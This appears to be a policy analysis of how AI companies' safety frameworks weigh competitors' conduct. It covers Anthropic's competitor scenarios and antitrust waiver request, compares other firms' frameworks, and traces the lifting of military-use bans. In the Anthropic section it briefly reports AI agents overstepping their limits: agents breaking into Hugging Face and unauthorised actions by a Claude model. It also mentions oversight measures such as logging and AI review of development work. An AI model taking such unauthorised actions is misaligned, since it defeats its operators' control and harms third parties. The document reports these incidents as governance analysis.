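The gap between Anthropic's own plan and its recommendation depends on the threshold. For help with known biological and chemical weapons, there is almost no gap, because Anthropic will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections and expects to keep meeting its recommendation. For novel weapons, where a model could replace one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, the recommendation would probably call for security at about level 4 on a scale from the research organisation RAND, which is meant to withstand most operations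 by leading state hackers. Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses and to advise policymakers on detecting such threats early, but it does not promise level 4 security.

The difference is largest for AI that can automate AI research. The recommendations include controls strict enough to stop even the company's chief executive from bypassing its internal rules on model use. Anthropic's plans include ambitious security research, logging all critical AI-development work and using AI to look for problems in the logs, systematic tests of its models' alignment, and outside review of its risk reports. These are substantial measures, but for most of them an outsider could check only whether Anthropic had carried them out. Under the recommendation, a company would need a convincing argument that catastrophe is unlikely, and Anthropic does not guarantee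 that it will have one.

Anthropic sets out its goals for improving these protections in a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap. It describes them as public goals that it will grade itself against, not hard commitments, but says it will try not to weaken a goal just because it has failed to reach it.

### The three scenarios in Appendix A

Appendix A, "Commitments Related to Competitors", contains the only circumstances in which Anthropic must do more because of what its rivals do.

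| Scenario | Trigger | Evidence standard | Anthropic's duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and no competitor will soon develop one | "Clear evidence" about the competitors | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and deployment as needed, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
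| Competitors have strong safety measures | Every competitor that has, or will soon have, a highly capable model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | "Strong evidence" about all of them | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction, as far as it can tell, and delay development and deployment until it does |
| General upleveling | A competitor has a safeguard that is significantly better than Anthropic's and that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | "Strong evidence" | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay anything |

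The table has no row for the situation Anthropic wrote the new policy to address, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. In that situation, the appendix does not require Anthropic to delay. If even one developer at the frontier is reckless, Anthropic no longer has to match all the careful ones, although it would still have to make an effort to adopt any single safeguard that was clearly better and affordable.

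The evidence standards have a similar effect. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" a rival's failings before it loosens its safeguards, so they should stay in place if it can't find out. Anthropic has to take on its stricter duties only when it has clear or strong evidence, so a lack of information means those duties do not arise. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its best judgement. The lead scenario is also easier to leave than to enter, because Anthropic needs clear evidence about its competitors to enter it but only has to stop believing in its lead to leave.

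Anthropic states that the appendix sets a minimum, and that it would "strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" to make its models safer even in cases the scenarios do not cover. Since April 2026 it has also stated explicitly that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, which it says was always true. Neither statement commits Anthropic to pausing. It could "strongly consider" a pause every time and still decide against it.

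### What counts as "highly capable"

Both scenarios that can force a delay depend on the term "highly capable". Section 3.6 defines a highly capable model as one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and development. Neither scenario therefore covers biological risk alone, such as a model that could help design a new pathogen.

Anthropic reaches the threshold if its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. It also reaches the threshold if it observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the normal rate, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research. Anthropic compares this pace with the rate it would otherwise expect and with the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI.

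Doubling the rate means fitting two years of progress into one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, a ninefold gain, so doubling the rate would mean an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in a year. The July 2026 revision made the test harder to meet in one respect, because Anthropic would not treat the threshold as crossed if AI tools greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it enough to keep overall progress constant.

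On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, Anthropic had written in the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. Zinner sees no contradiction, since the system card is about a single model and the statement to investors is about where the research is heading.

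The difference matters for Appendix A. Section 3.6 applies the label "highly capable" to individual models, so Mythos 5.2 is not highly capable. But the lead scenario also covers a model that Anthropic "will imminently develop", and the company would find it hard to tell investors that it expects such models while denying that one is close.

Even so, neither of the strict scenarios seems to apply. Amodei has written that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), so Anthropic is unlikely to have "clear evidence" of a comfortable lead. He has also described the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as a warning for everyone, and said that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Since its chief executive holds this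 view, Anthropic probably does not have strong evidence that all its competitors have catastrophic risk under control.

### Critics, and what Anthropic has done since

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, gave Anthropic credit in early 2026 for openly admitting in advance that it would not keep its old promises. But he argued that people had relied on those promises, and that breaking them would make it harder for anyone to trust Anthropic's later commitments, or for companies and governments to coordinate. This objection is central to the new policy because conditional commitments only work if others believe them. If Anthropic promises to match careful competitors, the promise gives a competitor a reason to be careful only if it expects Anthropic to follow through.

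Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the company's share prospectus that, apart from hosting outside evaluators, Anthropic would not slow down on its own. He also read the prospectus as describing a business plan centred on AI that improves AI, with the company expecting to lose to its rivals if it fails to build it. If he is right, the model that would trigger Appendix A's strictest duties is also the one Anthropic most needs commercially.

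Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund write in their GovAI commentary that safety frameworks have served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. A change to the first and best-known framework may therefore affect what lawmakers regard as normal. The 2025 GovAI brief that Williams co-wrote describes a risk of gradual erosion when companies judge themselves against one another without a fixed standard. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this risk, because its industry-wide recommendations are a fixed standard of sorts and the company has to report whether it believes it is meeting them.

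Since February, Anthropic has been more cautious than its policy requires. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 the company paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, one of which involved unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5. In November, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure model weights and improve its alignment work. He said no security incident had prompted the delay. The company has also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

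OpenAI had already disclosed a pause in some of its own training, so Anthropic's steps are only weak evidence against the claim that unilateral restraint is pointless. They are better evidence that Anthropic was sincere when it wrote that it would strongly consider pausing. But the pauses were short, and Anthropic chose their length. A company can pause for six weeks without losing its place, whereas a pause under the 2023 commitment would have lasted until the safeguards were ready.

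Amodei also announced an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found this so inadequate that he was nearly speechless. If six more generations of Claude follow once self-improvement takes off, which he considers an optimistic assumption, the waiting periods would total 84 days. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and now thinks slowing to 85 km/h would have been a more accurate comparison. Amodei calls the waiting period a small first step.

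Amodei argues against stopping altogether on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that safe AI is possible. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that safe AI was impossible. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this optimism without arguing for it.

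### Marginal risk, redactions and amendments

Anthropic can still justify going ahead by pointing to its rivals, but it has to do so in a Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. If it concludes that AI systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry, and defends its decision partly on the ground that others pose the risk anyway, it must also cover how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors, how the comparison affected its judgement, what benefits come from carrying on, and what it has done to alert the public and press for regulation. The last requirement derives from the 2024 promise to lobby. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve the report, but if the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve it.

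This is a better procedure than OpenAI's, where the chief executive can decide alone and the board must step in to stop him. Anthropic has given no sign of having used its own procedure. The part of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) on misaligned models rests on claims about Anthropic's own systems, such as that they are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company has failed to notice.

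Section 3.5 lets Anthropic redact material from the public version to comply with legal obligations, such as export controls, "national security restrictions" and contracts with third parties. Because contracts are included, a defence ministry could secure a redaction through the terms of a purchase, without any secrecy law. Anthropic may also redact to protect trade secrets, public safety or privacy, and these grounds are not exhaustive. It must disclose that each redaction exists and aim to give a brief reason, though it warns that the reason will often be very general.

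Outside reviewers get a fuller version of the report than the public does. Anthropic removes only what the law forbids it to share or what it must withhold to keep its legal rights. It would presumably have to keep classified material from a reviewer without clearance. Anthropic must get a full outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out so much that a reader couldn't judge its conclusions. In other cases the Trust can ask for one, a power it has had since April 2026. Anthropic must also give the unredacted report to at least 200 employees. Until July, it had to give the report to all staff with regular clearance.

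A report that relies on marginal risk needs the Trust's approval, but the board can change the policy itself after only consulting the Trust. If the Trust refused to approve a report that relied on competitors' behaviour, the board could in principle remove the approval requirement from the policy and publish the new version the same day. This would be highly visible, which may make it unlikely. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust in any case.

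### The request for an antitrust waiver

Anthropic's argument leads to the usual remedy for a collective action problem, an agreement that covers everyone. But competitors who agree to slow the improvement of their products may be breaking antitrust law. Quartz (2026) reported in June that Anthropic thought a credible slowdown would require several well-resourced developers, in several countries, to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on one another. The company thought this would be harder than arms control, because training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos and whoever cheats could take the lead.

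Amodei's September essay turned this into a plan. Each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access its own employees have, which Anthropic committed to do at once. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, the United States and its allies would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments. Amodei asked Washington for a narrow antitrust waiver so that the companies could hold their talks. According to Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, governments would only need to permit these discussions, not take part in them.

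A waiver could make Appendix A more useful by letting companies show one another the evidence about capabilities and safeguards that the scenarios require, which Anthropic now has to guess at from outside. But a waiver would not oblige anyone to cooperate. A developer that preferred to race could stay away, leaving Anthropic in the situation it cites as its reason for not pausing alone. An American waiver would also not resolve the legal question in Europe, because, as Constantin notes, the EU abolished individual exemptions of this kind in 2004.

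OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with Amodei about pacing but said two days later that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption or legislation. OpenAI's policy chief then confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. On 18 September four consumers sued the three companies and SpaceXAI, alleging an illegal agreement to slow the improvement of competing products. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes the alleged victims as paying subscribers.

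Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that the plaintiffs built their case almost entirely on public statements. They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's reply as an acceptance, and they cite the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating. Whatever the court decides, the suit gives a cautious company a reason not to request a waiver.

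According to the headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the Trump administration called the companies' request for an exemption "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to shut out competitors. Law360 describes the exemption they sought from Congress and regulators as broad, whereas the one in Amodei's essay is narrow. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, consider the request a ruse and propose another way to organise safety talks.

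An analysis in Lawfare argues that uncertainty about antitrust law discourages developers from working together on safety, whether or not the legal danger is real, and that a coordinated pause raises the problem most sharply. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) considers whether existing law already leaves room for such cooperation or regulators need to give clearer guidance. Guidance might be enough for companies that want to compare safeguards, but it would help less with an agreement to delay new models, because the delay that supposedly harms customers is the purpose of the agreement.

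In November Amodei turned to legislation with a second essay, which proposes a federal law with required risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a limit on how fast AI may improve itself, and measures to pace frontier development. Unlike a waiver, such a law would bind companies that refused to talk. It would also weaken the plaintiffs' argument that no agency had compelled the companies to act as they did. It would not bind Chinese developers. For them, Amodei proposes diplomacy while the United States keeps its export controls.

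## Competitor provisions at Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI

OpenAI and Anthropic have separate provisions about rivals, with triggers and conditions that outsiders can examine. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon instead compare their models with rivals' as part of their ordinary risk assessments. At these companies, a rival's release can change which safeguards a model needs without any executive invoking a clause, and the public may never hear about it.

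### Google DeepMind's two revisions

Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, did not measure risk against competitors' models, according to Williams and colleagues. Version 2.0 of the *Frontier Safety Framework*, published on 4 February 2025, did so in very broad terms. The company described some of its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". This sentence covered everything in the framework, from testing to security, and included no trigger and no minimum that Google would keep regardless of what others did. Read literally, it would have let Google stop testing its models for dangerous abilities because other companies weren't testing theirs.

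Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* removed that sentence on 22 September 2025. Google kept the claim that its safeguards would protect society effectively only if all relevant organisations provided similar protection. This claim concerns what the safeguards can achieve and doesn't reserve a right to drop them.

However, version 3.0 gave competitors a larger role in two other places. In one, Google may now consider what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them when it judges whether a model's safeguards are good enough for release. Google reasons that if similar models have few protections, the marginal risk of its own release "is likely low".

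The other change concerns how well Google protects a model's weights from theft. In February, Google could adjust its recommended security level if a model was no more capable than widely available models that had "not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". From September it was enough that similar public models had weaker security. The February condition at least required some evidence that the capability was harmless, since people were already using it widely without a known disaster. The September condition can be met even if a competitor's model has already helped someone carry out an attack. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced version 3.0 without mentioning either change.

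The current version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from 17 April and keeps both comparisons. It raises the recommended security for dangerous misuse capabilities to "Security Level 2+", which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal or terrorist groups. But Google can still treat lower security as adequate if, for example, it matches the security of other models with similar capabilities. Google does not specify which models, so it could in principle pick the least protected ones. OpenAI, by contrast, promises to stay more protective than the rival it cites.

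Google's comparison is narrower than OpenAI's in some ways. When deciding on releases, Google compares its models only with publicly available ones, whereas OpenAI's clause also covers models that a rival has developed but not released. Google measures its misuse thresholds against a world without generative AI, so a rival's release can't move a model back below one. When Google reviews models that could automate AI research or undermine human control, its list of deployment factors does not include competitors' models. This fits the argument that loss-of-control risks at different companies add up. The comparison still applies to decisions about securing those models' weights.

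It is hard to tell who at Google would make the comparison. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind (2025) named bodies that could approve its response to a dangerous capability, including its AGI Safety Council. Version 3.1 leaves the decision to "the appropriate governance function". In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of GovAI's staff welcomed the new security level but objected that Google does not explain who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree.

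Google also has no duty to disclose that a rival's weak safeguards influenced a decision. It aims to tell government authorities when a model at a critical threshold poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". If Google concluded that its model added little risk because similar models were already available, it could argue that this condition didn't apply.

Google DeepMind's framework has no express exception for national security. But the company treats small, private deployments as potentially much less risky than public ones, and a deployment on a closed government network might count as one. The company can also skip the assessment of dangerous capabilities for low-risk releases to a few trusted testers.

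### Why one company's security may be worth little

Google justifies comparing itself with other developers mainly by the risk of model theft. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) calls security a "collective-action problem" because one developer's precautions lose much of their social value unless others take them too. A thief who wants a model with a certain ability can steal one from whichever company has the weakest security.

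For example, suppose two companies have equally capable models, and a thief has a 10% chance of stealing Google's and a 50% chance of stealing the other company's. A thief who attacks only the easier target succeeds 50% of the time. If Google spent heavily to cut its figure to 1%, that thief would still succeed 50% of the time, so society becomes safer only when the other company improves.

The same example shows why this is a better argument against spending more on security than for protecting less. A foreign intelligence service can attack both companies, and if the two attempts are independent, it has a 55% chance of stealing at least one model. Google's expensive improvement would reduce that chance only to 50.5%. But if Google let the risk of its own model being stolen rise from 10% to 40%, the chance of losing at least one model would rise to 70%.

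The argument is strongest where the rival has published its weights. Anyone can then download that model, so strict security for an equally capable one does little to prevent misuse. The argument still depends on Google's judgement that the two models do not differ meaningfully in capability, and the framework sets no test for that.

Google DeepMind recommends its highest security level, RAND's level 4, for models that could fully replace any of its teams working on AI capabilities, but stresses that the whole field must adopt this level. Anthropic similarly recommends this level to the industry without promising to meet it alone. If every developer waits for the others, none will build the protection they all recommend. Google DeepMind expects that protection to take time to develop.

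### How Meta's threshold depended on its rivals

Meta's first framework went further than Google's, because a rival's model could determine whether Meta's own model counted as dangerous. The February 2025 framework sorted models into three levels by how much they would help with a "threat scenario", a specific route to a catastrophe (Meta, 2025). A model was critical if it would "uniquely enable" a scenario and Meta could not mitigate the risk. Meta would stop developing such a model. A model was high if it gave attackers "significant uplift" without enabling the scenario, and Meta would not release it until safeguards had reduced the risk to moderate.

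One of Meta's scenarios involved a model that could find and exploit flaws in popular software that would take human experts a month or more to find. If Meta trained such a model and no other model could do this, Meta's model would uniquely enable the scenario, and Meta would have to stop development unless it had adequate safeguards.

Suppose a rival had released an equally capable model in February. Attackers could already get the same help elsewhere, so Meta's model would no longer be unique or critical, although nothing about it had changed. It might still be high risk, because the uplift would be large if Meta measured it against human experts. If Meta measured it against the rival's model, the uplift would be close to zero and Meta could release its own model.

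The scenario might even have fallen outside Meta's framework, which covered only "net new" outcomes, meaning those attackers could not already achieve with existing tools. Meta would have broken no promise and invoked no clause, so it would have had nothing to acknowledge.

Meta's threshold is based on uniqueness, so if two companies using its definition had models with the same dangerous capability, both models would fall below the critical level just as that capability became easier to get.

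Meta has since dropped most of this. In its replacement, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the main test is whether a model could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, which a model can do even if a rival's could do the same. Meta also now defines net new outcomes as those that attackers couldn't achieve with existing tools "but without access to general-purpose AI". So despite the rival's February release, Meta's model would now be rated at least high risk, and Meta could deploy it only with safeguards that reduced the risk to moderate or lower.

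Some of the tests behind these ratings use fixed numbers. If a model solves at least 75% of any category of simple hacking challenges, with ten attempts at each task, Meta provisionally rates it high until it has done harder tests. In an example for biology, Meta requires a model to refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on a benchmark of dangerous questions, and at least 40% of the time when testers try to get around its safeguards with typical methods. The 40% figure doesn't depend on what rivals do, though reasonable people could think it is far too low.

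Meta now uses the phrase "uniquely enable" only in its definition of a critical model. A model is critical if continuing to develop it could substantially contribute to a threat scenario, or if deploying it could uniquely enable one and Meta can't mitigate the risk in the planned setting. A rival's release could still keep a model from meeting the deployment test. This would matter less than before, because Meta must reduce the risk to the same level before deploying either a high or a critical model. The critical level also brings tighter control of the weights and limits on further development, but Meta has replaced "Stop development" with permission to continue if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels".

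Meta also takes competitors into account by testing a "reference class" of comparable models alongside its own. When it judges the risk that remains after safeguards, it considers evaluations and reported incidents from other relevant models. These comparisons could influence a close decision, but readers might notice, because Meta promises a preparedness report for each frontier release. The report will include the reference class results and the reasons for deploying, though Meta may redact trade secrets.

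Meta is also clearer than Google about who decides. Its Chief AI Officer and Director of Alignment and Risk set a model's risk level. One passage lets either of them approve deployment, but another requires the Chief AI Officer's approval.

### Microsoft and Amazon

Microsoft and Amazon compare their models with tools that are already available. Both published frameworks in February 2025, which Williams and colleagues examined in a brief that October. Microsoft considers "the marginal capability uplift" a model provides over other tools and information, including "currently available open-weights models". Amazon looks for uplift beyond "other publicly available research or existing tools". Amazon does not mention AI models there, and the brief concludes only that "existing tools" might include them.

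This is milder than OpenAI's clause because it affects how a company measures danger but doesn't explicitly allow the company to weaken its safeguards. Microsoft's reference to open-weight models is also reasonable, since nobody can recall published weights and attackers will keep whatever help those models give them.

But a baseline that includes other AI models rises as those models improve. As an invented example, suppose that a novice has a 1% chance of completing a dangerous task with a search engine, 6% with the best open-weight model and 8% with a company's new model. The company applies its strict safeguards only to models that add at least five percentage points. Its new model needs the safeguards if the baseline is the search engine, because it adds seven points, but not if the baseline is the open-weight model, because it adds only two. A year later, open-weight models reach 8%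 and the company's next model reaches 12%. That model adds only four points to the new baseline, so it still doesn't need the strict safeguards, although a novice using it is twelve times as likely to succeed as one using the search engine.

Google and Meta avoid this problem where they measure against a world without generative AI.

### xAI

xAI has revised its framework at least twice since Williams and colleagues compared the industry's policies. In October 2025 they found that at least six of thirteen organisations referred to risk relative to competitors. They named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, but not xAI. Their count was a minimum, and it predates both revisions, so it is only weak evidence about xAI's current policy.

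xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated 31 December, covers malicious use and loss of control. In the current version, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) of 30 June, the company groups the behaviours it tests into three kinds: abuse potential, such as vulnerability to tricks that defeat a model's refusals; concerning propensities, such as deceiving users; and dual-use capabilities, such as hacking. These categories describe the model itself. A company that used them could still let rivals' models influence which safeguards it thought sufficient, as Google does.

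### The provisions compared

The table sorts the provisions by mechanism. Under conditional adoption, a company follows its own framework only if others act similarly. A relative threshold makes a model's danger level depend on what other models can do. In a relative evaluation, the company considers other models or tools when it measures a model's risk or chooses its safeguards.

| Company and version | Mechanism | Wording | Who decides | Must it disclose the comparison? |
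|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 (replaced) | Conditional adoption | Adoption "may depend on" what others adopt | Corporate bodies, such as the AGI Safety Council | No |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Relative evaluation | Security may change if similar public models have "weaker security applied" | An unnamed "governance function" | No |
| Meta, February 2025 (replaced) | Relative threshold | "Uniquely enable" | A leadership team | No specific duty |
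| Meta, current | Mostly a fixed baseline, with a relative threshold in one part of the critical level | "Substantially contribute"; "uniquely enable" | Chief AI Officer and Director of Alignment and Risk | Yes, in a preparedness report, with redactions |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Relative evaluation | "Marginal capability uplift" | The company itself | Williams and colleagues report no such duty |
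| Amazon, February 2025 | Relative evaluation | Uplift beyond "existing tools" | The company itself | Williams and colleagues report no such duty |
| xAI, June 2026 | Not established | None identified in the October 2025 comparison | Not established | Not established |

These provisions can also affect one another. Williams and colleagues point out that Meta weighed benefits as well as risks when deciding how to release models below its critical level, which made it more likely to release them with lighter safeguards. Companies that compared themselves with Meta could then have weakened their own safeguards. For example, if Meta published the weights of a capable model, Microsoft's baseline would rise, Google could recommend weaker security for a similar model, and OpenAI might be able to invoke its competitor clause.

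### How the frameworks scored in December 2025

*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* lists this kind of comparison among the industry's weaknesses. Researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. Each of the 780 judgements includes a score, supporting quotations, reasons and suggestions for improvement. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

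The study breaks the results into four areas. The "peer ceiling" is the score for combining all twelve companies' best practices.

| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

The researchers found that several companies measure their risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards across the industry over time. They discuss this alongside phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", which leave major decisions to a company's discretion.

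All twelve companies scored below 25% for defining their risk tolerance, the most risk they are willing to accept, which helps explain why such weakening would be hard to spot. If a company stated its tolerance as a probability of a given harm, outsiders could see when a comparison with rivals had pushed it past the limit. Google's promise to reduce risk to "an acceptable level" gives them no specific limit to check against.

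The researchers also found that some commitments had weakened without clear justification. They argue that outsiders can't easily tell sensible revisions from retreats without a log of changes and reasons. In its September 2025 revision, for example, Google withdrew one competitor provision and broadened another without explaining either change in its list of past versions.

The scores measure whether commitments were present, not how good they were. The researchers acknowledge that scoring involves subjective judgement and that written policies may not match what companies do. The study predates version 3.1 of Google's framework and used Meta's older one. Meta has since specified more clearly who makes decisions and removed most of its relative threshold, so it would probably score better now.

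A later assessment is consistent with this for Meta, though it covers far more than safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index moved Meta up from sixth to fourth place, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh and received a failing grade.

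## How OpenAI, Google and Meta lifted their bans on military use

OpenAI and Anthropic have given no sign of relaxing a safeguard because a rival was careless. Limits on military use, which were in documents other than the safety policies, proved much easier to relax. In less than thirteen months, OpenAI narrowed its ban, Meta made an exception to its own, and Google deleted a list of uses it had promised to avoid. All three eventually cited competition between democracies and authoritarian states, and none blamed a competitor's weak safeguards.

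### OpenAI narrows its ban

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies prohibited activity with a "high risk of physical harm" and gave "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* reported that the new version told customers not to harm themselves or others and gave "develop or use weapons" as an example. The new version did not mention armed forces. An army that used ChatGPT to summarise supply contracts would have broken the old rule but not the new one.

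OpenAI did not announce the change, and its changelog listed only clearer wording and more guidance for particular services. According to The Information, the deletion went mostly unnoticed until The Intercept reported it two days later.

Niko Felix, an OpenAI spokesman, gave two reasons for the change. OpenAI wanted a few universal principles that ordinary users could easily understand and remember, such as "Don't harm others." It also wanted to take on some national-security work, such as building cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Engadget's *OpenAI's policy no longer explicitly bans the use of its technology* quoted a fuller statement, in which OpenAI said it was already working with DARPA on tools to protect open-source software that critical infrastructure relies on, and that it was unclear whether the old ban on "military" use allowed this.

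The DARPA explanation is the better of the two, since a ban on "military" use does seem to cover a project with a military agency, even a defensive one. But OpenAI removed both "military" and "warfare", when it could have made an exception for defensive cybersecurity or removed only "military". The clarity explanation is weaker because Felix declined to say whether the new ban on harm covered all military use, which the old text had explicitly banned.

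He did say that the remaining prohibitions covered use by anyone, "including by the military". Nobody could use OpenAI's technology to develop or use weapons, injure people, destroy property or break into computer systems. OpenAI told Engadget that it also forbade communications surveillance.

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who had written a 2022 paper with OpenAI researchers on risks including military use, thought the new policy put legality ahead of safety. The text supports her reading. The Independent reported that it offered customers "flexibility" in how they used the services, provided they obeyed the law and harmed nobody. Much of warfare is lawful, so requiring customers to obey the law does little to restrain an army.

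The old ban had been weaker in practice than its wording suggested. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor at the time, resold OpenAI's models and began offering GPT-4 to defence customers in June 2023. Gizmodo, citing a WIRED investigation, reported that the Pentagon experimented with Microsoft's version that year, while OpenAI's ban was in force. Microsoft confirmed that its service had been available to the government under Microsoft's own terms. A usage policy binds the customers who agree to it, so the Pentagon could avoid OpenAI's policy by buying from Microsoft. OpenAI had also refused in 2023 to tell The Intercept whether it would enforce the ban.

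### From cybersecurity to shooting down drones

OpenAI's first defence projects after the change matched its explanation fairly well. Besides the DARPA work, it said its tools would support an initiative to prevent suicide among veterans. Microsoft went further and in April 2024 pitched OpenAI's image generator to the Pentagon for use in command and control software. The Intercept (2024) later reported that US Africa Command, which runs American military operations in most of Africa, was buying Microsoft cloud services that included OpenAI's tools.

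In October 2024 OpenAI (2024) made a general case for national-security work, arguing that democracies should lead in developing AI and that, with proper safeguards, AI could protect people, deter adversaries and even prevent wars. Its examples of such work were scientific research, logistics, translation and the study of civilian harm. Two internal teams, Product Policy and National Security, would lead a review of each proposed use. OpenAI repeated that its policies prohibited anyone from using its technology to harm people, destroy property or develop weapons.

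Six weeks later OpenAI partnered with Anduril, a company that makes autonomous weapons. Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* (2024) reported that the companies would train OpenAI's models on Anduril's data about drones, to help "detect, assess and respond to" potentially lethal threats from the air. This is hard to reconcile with a ban on destroying property, because one response to a hostile drone is to shoot it down. A reasonable person might accept that exception, since the drone is a weapon and destroying it can save lives.

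The limits of the exception are unclear. ASDNews' *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership* (2024) reproduced the joint announcement, which focused on unmanned aircraft but also described a threat from "legacy manned platforms", meaning aircraft with crews. A system that helps to track and assess drones could do much the same for crewed aircraft. Eleven months after dropping its military ban, OpenAI was therefore working on part of a weapon system, and its published rule on weapons had not changed.

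### Project Maven and Google's 2018 pledge

Google's ban began with a 2018 protest by thousands of its employees against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to identify objects in drone footage. Google was one of the contractors. Fortune (2024) reports that the employees feared the military would use their work to kill people and argued that they had not signed up to work for the military. Google decided not to renew the contract.

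In June 2018 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published a set of AI principles. A passage headed "AI applications we will not pursue" listed technologies likely to cause overall harm, surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms, and weapons or other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people or directly facilitate injury.

Google's ban was much narrower than OpenAI's old one. Pichai wrote that Google would keep working with governments and the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. Google could still sell the Pentagon an email system, for example. It gave up work like Maven, where the software was close to a decision to kill, though even there the wording left some room for argument about what "directly" meant.

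Google's withdrawal did not stop Maven. Palantir, a data-analysis company with long-standing ties to US intelligence agencies, supplies the current system, and Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex* (2026) reports that the Pentagon now uses it throughout the armed forces. The case only partly supports the marginal-risk argument for competitor clauses, because Google's employees also wanted to avoid taking part in killing, and they got their way on that for nearly seven years.

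### Google deletes the list

On 4 February 2025 Google removed the whole passage. Love, Solon and Alba (2025), in *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*, confirmed the old wording from screenshots. The replacement principles name no forbidden use. In them, Google promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" (SiliconANGLE, *Google quietly changes stance on using AI for weapons or surveillance*, 2025) and refers to international law and human rights.

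Google announced the new principles but not the deletion. The same day, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, published a blog post about the principles. According to Fortune (2025), the post did not mention the 2018 promises. The Verge credits The Washington Post with noticing that Google had removed them. When journalists asked about the weapons pledge, Google referred them to the blog post.

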